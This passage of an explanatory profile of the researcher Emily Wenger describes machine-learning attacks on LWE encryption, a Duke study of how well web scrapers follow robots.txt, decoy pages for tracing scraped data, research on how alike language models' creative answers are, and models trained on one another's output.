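A separate group at Radboud University and the University of Bergen questioned whether the attack needed a transformer. *NoMod* (Bassotto, Franch and colleagues, 2025) uses a kind of linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. If a result has wrapped around, as when 25 becomes 2, NoMod treats it as a bad measurement and gives it little weight. After lattice reduction, few enough results wrap around that the fitted weights reveal the secret directly.

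NoMod took 17.5 hours to recover a 350-entry binary secret in which half the entries were ones. Picante had taken 307 hours to recover a secret of that length with 60 ones. NoMod also used better lattice reduction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the transformer, but it shows that the problems Picante solved did not require one. NoMod usually did about as well as Verde or somewhat worse, with far less computing. With 512 entries and Kyber's modulus, it recovered only secrets with at most six non-zero entries.

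In 2025 Wenger and her Meta colleagues Eshika Saxena, Alberto Alfarano and Lauter published a method for teaching transformers to do modular addition with many numbers. The model gives its answer as a point that should lie on a circle. Early in training, its answers tend to drift towards the centre, which is equally far from every point on the circle, and the model stops learning. The researchers added a penalty that keeps the answers away from the centre, and included easier examples with more zeros. The sums did not include the random errors used in LWE, so this was not yet an attack on LWE.

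Alfarano and colleagues applied these ideas to SALSA in April 2026, after Wenger had moved to Duke. They also trained the model on the same examples many times, which Charton and Julia Kempe had found helpful for modular multiplication. The attack could now recover secrets with up to eight non-zero entries in the cruel positions, instead of three. With 256 entries and a modulus of about 2²⁰, it recovered binary secrets with 70 ones, compared with 33 for Verde and 31 for NoMod. The team also estimated that it would recover 98% of secrets with 33 ones, compared with 33% for Verde.

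Lattice reduction for all the experiments took about 42 million processor hours, although the team found that artificial examples, which took little computing to make, worked equally well for studying the attack. Alfarano and colleagues concluded that their method outperformed attacks without machine learning that used similar amounts of computing, but the only such attack in their main comparison was Cool and Cruel. They did not test the versions of the primal attack that Karenin and colleagues had used. With a modulus of Kyber's size, their best result was recovering a binary secret with 14 ones among 256 entries, about 5%, whereas more than two-thirds of a secret's entries are typically non-zero in Kyber's smallest standard setting.

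## What does her group at Duke study, and what does she say about AI?

Wenger's group, the Argus Lab, started in 2024 and is named after Hera's watchman in Greek mythology. According to its *About us* page, the lab studies security and privacy problems in AI models, with a focus on problems that occur in the real world. Alongside her research on encryption, Wenger has more recently studied how AI developers collect training data from websites and why different AI models give such similar answers.

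Her co-authors from Duke on these subjects include Taein Kim, Karstan Bock, Claire Luo, Amanda Liswood and Hung Anh Vu, though they may not all be members of her lab, the Argus Lab. In May 2026 the lab had no openings. It expected to have some for master's students and undergraduates that autumn, but Wenger was unlikely to take new PhD students.

### Scrapers and robots.txt

As a student, Wenger argued that websites were better placed than individuals to keep photos away from data collectors. Many websites rely on robots.txt, a file that states which bots may read which pages and how quickly, but bots can ignore it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) measured how often bots comply. Wenger was the corresponding author, and the paper appeared at the Internet Measurement Conference.

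The team used anonymised records of about 3.9 million requests to 36 Duke websites in February and March 2025. Over 40 days they observed 130 bots that identified themselves. Two of these, Applebot, run by Apple, and YisouSpider, run by a Chinese search engine, accounted for about 31% of all traffic.

For the main experiment, Duke changed the robots.txt file on one busy site every two weeks. The original file closed only a few pages to bots. The second version added a 30-second wait between page requests, the third closed everything except one section, and the fourth closed the whole site. At the university's request, the last two versions exempted eight bots, most of them from search engines such as Google and Bing.

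For the second version, the researchers defined compliance as the share of gaps between a bot's requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the stricter versions, compliance was the share of requests that went to permitted pages or to robots.txt itself, which bots may always read. The averages in the table give more weight to busier bots. SEO crawlers gather information for companies that help websites rank higher in search results. Headless browsers, which scrapers often use, run without a visible window.

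| Type of bot | 30-second wait | One section open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEO crawlers | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| AI assistants | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| AI data scrapers | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| Search-engine crawlers | 77.7% | 36.5% | 18.6% |
| Headless browsers | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| All types, including three not shown | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

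Average compliance fell as the rules got stricter, and Kim and colleagues concluded that bots comply less with stricter rules. But many bots were already waiting 30 seconds between requests before Duke asked them to. Among the most common bots, only six became significantly more compliant when Duke introduced the wait, compared with twelve under each of the stricter sets of rules. The stricter rules therefore changed the behaviour of more bots, even though many others ignored them.

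Some rows of the table also depend on very few bots. The figures for AI assistants are identical to those for a single bot, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User. The low average for search-engine crawlers, 18.6%, is hard to interpret because the five that the researchers list individually all scored at least 36% when the site was closed. The average must include others, possibly the exempt bots that had permission to read the pages.

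Compliance varied widely among AI companies' bots. When the site was closed, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot requested nothing except robots.txt. Bytespider, whose owner ByteDance does not promise to comply, scored 3%. Wenger's former colleagues Shan and Zhao co-wrote an earlier study of seven AI bots, in which the six whose owners promised to comply did so. Promises were less reliable in the larger Duke study. The SEO company BrightEdge promises to respect robots.txt, but its bot scored zero when the site was closed.

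A bot also has to read the file before it can follow a new rule. In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of 47 bots never read the file. On three other Duke sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it at least once a week.

All of these results rely on the names that bots give themselves, and anyone can program a scraper to call itself Googlebot. To look for impostors, the researchers checked which network each request came from. If at least 90% of a bot's traffic came from one network, they treated requests from other networks as suspicious. They found possible impostors of 18 bots, but few suspicious requests, such as 33 of 9,103 for Googlebot and 381 of 15,132 for Baidu's crawler. The method can raise false alarms, as one of the "suspicious" networks for AhrefsBot seems to belong to Ahrefs, which runs the bot. It can also miss impostors, because Duke's security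 tools may block some before they reach the records. A scraper that poses as an ordinary person's browser would not be among the 130 bots.

### Decoy pages

Website records show when a bot copied a page, but not what happened to the copy. In the summer of 2025, Wenger led a student project that tried to trace the copied data. The students built "honeypots", fake web pages designed to attract AI scrapers. Four undergraduates, Adonias Ketema, Hamza Ayfan, James Xiao and Eva Aggarwal, worked with the graduate student Zini Yang, according to Rhodes iiD's *Duke Students Set Digital Traps* (2025).

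The students wanted to know how long scraped content takes to reach an AI model and how much influence different scrapers have. Duke Data+'s *Building honeypots to track AI web scrapers* (2025) explains that they also planned to test whether developers filter out false or low-quality text. The approach resembles the data isotopes in Wenger's dissertation. If a model repeats an invented fact that appeared only on a decoy page, its developer must have obtained the text of that page somehow. The Argus Lab's home page contains a string of unlikely personal and business names, which may be such decoys.

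Wenger told Rhodes iiD that most people never see web scraping, despite its enormous scale, and that the team wanted to make it more transparent.

### Do different models have different ideas?

Wenger's interest in training data also led her to study creativity. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had found that writers who used GPT-4 produced more creative stories than people working alone, but that their stories were more alike. Those writers had all used the same model. Wenger doubted that a mixture of models would restore the variety, pointing out in the Pratt School of Engineering's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* that commercial language models learn from the same internet and have the same goal.

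She tested the idea with Yoed Kenett, a cognitive neuroscientist at the Technion in Israel. *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026), published in the journal PNAS Nexus, reported that models' answers resembled one another far more than people's did. An earlier version of the paper, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), gave the detailed figures.

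They gave three standard creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people. In the Alternative Uses Test, each person or model lists up to ten uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In Forward Flow, participants start from a given word and repeatedly write the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 times. In the Divergent Association Task, participants list ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

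To measure how much two sets of answers differed, the researchers used a program that turns text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. They then calculated

distance = 1 − cos(S(A), S(B))

where A and B are the answers two people or two models gave to the same prompt, S turns each set into numbers, and cos measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A distance of 0 means that the answers match, and a distance near 1 means that they have little in common. The main comparison used one model from each of seven developers, so that closely related models would not distort the result.

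| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Models did about as well as people on originality but varied much less as a group. This is possible because originality is scored on one set of answers at a time, for example by how far a suggested use is from the object or how far apart the words in a list are. Suppose seven models all suggest making a fork into a wind chime. Each gets a good score for an unusual idea, but together they have produced only one idea, while seven people with more ordinary suggestions might produce seven.

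Other research supports the first half of this result. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) found that models beat the average person on such tests in most independent comparisons, although the most creative people still did better.

Wenger and Kenett checked whether the models merely shared a writing style. When they counted only one-word answers to the Alternative Uses Test, the gap between models and people shrank from 0.28 to 0.14. It was still large by the usual statistical standard, but the form of the answers may explain more of the original gap than the researchers suggested. They also found that the average distance between five of Meta's Llama models was 0.441, almost the same as the 0.445 between models from different companies, so switching to another company's model added hardly any variety.

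Telling the models to be imaginative raised the average distance between them on the Alternative Uses Test from 0.459 to 0.503. A stronger instruction, which also promised $200 for the highest score, raised it to 0.576. Wenger and Kenett called the improvement slight, though the stronger instruction closed about two-fifths of the gap with people. Even telling the models to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" increased the distance, to 0.492.

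The 22 models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5, Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1, Microsoft's Phi 3 and 3.5, Cohere's Command R, AI21's Jamba, and several from Mistral. None were versions of Anthropic's Claude. All date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* reports that larger models are more creative, but that the gains shrink as size increases. That finding is about how creative each model is, and more creative models could still share the same ideas.

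In a current project with Wenger and Richard So, students are collecting data on Spotify's new labels for AI-generated music, according to Duke Today. They want to know whether artists lose popularity after receiving a label, whether musicians change their work to avoid one, and whether marginalised artists are more likely to be labelled wrongly.

### Models that learn from one another

If models are alike because they share training data, they could become more alike as the internet fills with their output. Researchers first studied a simpler case, in which a model learns from its own output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how doing this repeatedly damages a model. Rare material seldom appears in the output, so each new version trains on less of it, and eventually the model produces nonsense.

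Wenger wrote a commentary on this work for Nature. In passages quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Learning From Its Own Nonsense Might Just Self-Destruct, Experts Warn*, she said the spread of AI-generated content "could be devastating to the models themselves". She also saw a fairness problem, because collapsed models overlook the less common parts of their training data.

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, studied what they considered a more realistic case. Several developers each have some private data, share some public data, and collect new text that all of their models have produced. At every update, each developer trains on this mixture:

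- a share α of newly generated text, drawn equally from all the models
- a share (1 − α)β of the developer's own private data
- a share (1 − α)(1 − β) of the original public data.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, for example, half of the training data is AI-generated, a quarter is private and a quarter is public.

The researchers first analysed linear regression, a simple statistical model. Errors keep growing with each update if all the data after the first round is generated (α = 1), but under fairly broad conditions they settle at a fixed level if developers keep using some real data. A small or moderate share of generated text can improve every developer's model, because it passes on information from private data that the other developers never see.

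They then tried this with three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Meta. They trained one copy on school mathematics problems and the other two on different sets of science questions, and updated all three 15 times. Without generated text, each copy did worse on the others' subjects. When half of the data was generated, the copies improved on those subjects, but their scores became much more alike.

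Vu and colleagues found that the same process had both a benefit and a drawback, but their experiment does not establish that training on one another's output caused the similar answers in the creativity study. The copies started out identical and were tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well they answered questions, not how varied their ideas were. The new text was also all AI-generated, whereas developers would collect a mixture of human and AI writing. According to its *AI and creativity* page, the Argus Lab is still studying what causes similarity between models and how to reduce it.

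### Public statements and outside relationships

Wenger has said that security research needs to catch up with AI. As a fifth-year doctoral student, she told AI and Faith that the open problem that interested her most was "how and if advanced AI systems can be made safer". She wanted to understand and reduce the weaknesses that appear as people come to rely on AI. She did not say how likely this was to succeed or whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

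In 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of copying her voice for ChatGPT. In the Pratt School of Engineering's *AI is on a Runaway Cybersecurity Train* (2024), Wenger compared this with the efforts of artists and publishers to keep their work out of training data. She hoped that a famous name would bring more resources to "figuring out proper legislation or guidelines". She said that fake pornography had been a problem ever since deepfakes became believable, but that the world realised how serious it was only after people used it to attack Taylor Swift.

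Her most practical advice came from the creativity study. She told the Pratt School of Engineering that anyone who wants an original idea or product should brainstorm with a diverse group of people instead of relying on AI. This makes sense for someone whose competitors are asking similar models the same question, but the people in the study worked alone, so it did not test group brainstorming. She also warned that relying too much on these tools would make all writing look the same, with similar words and grammar. The study supports this less, since its tests asked only for words and short phrases.

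Duke lists outside activities for Wenger with Meta and two law firms, BFA Law and Loevy and Loevy. Each entry may refer to her or to a member of her immediate family, and the list gives no dates or descriptions. The Meta entry is relevant to her research because the robots.txt study covered Meta's bots and the creativity study tested its Llama models.
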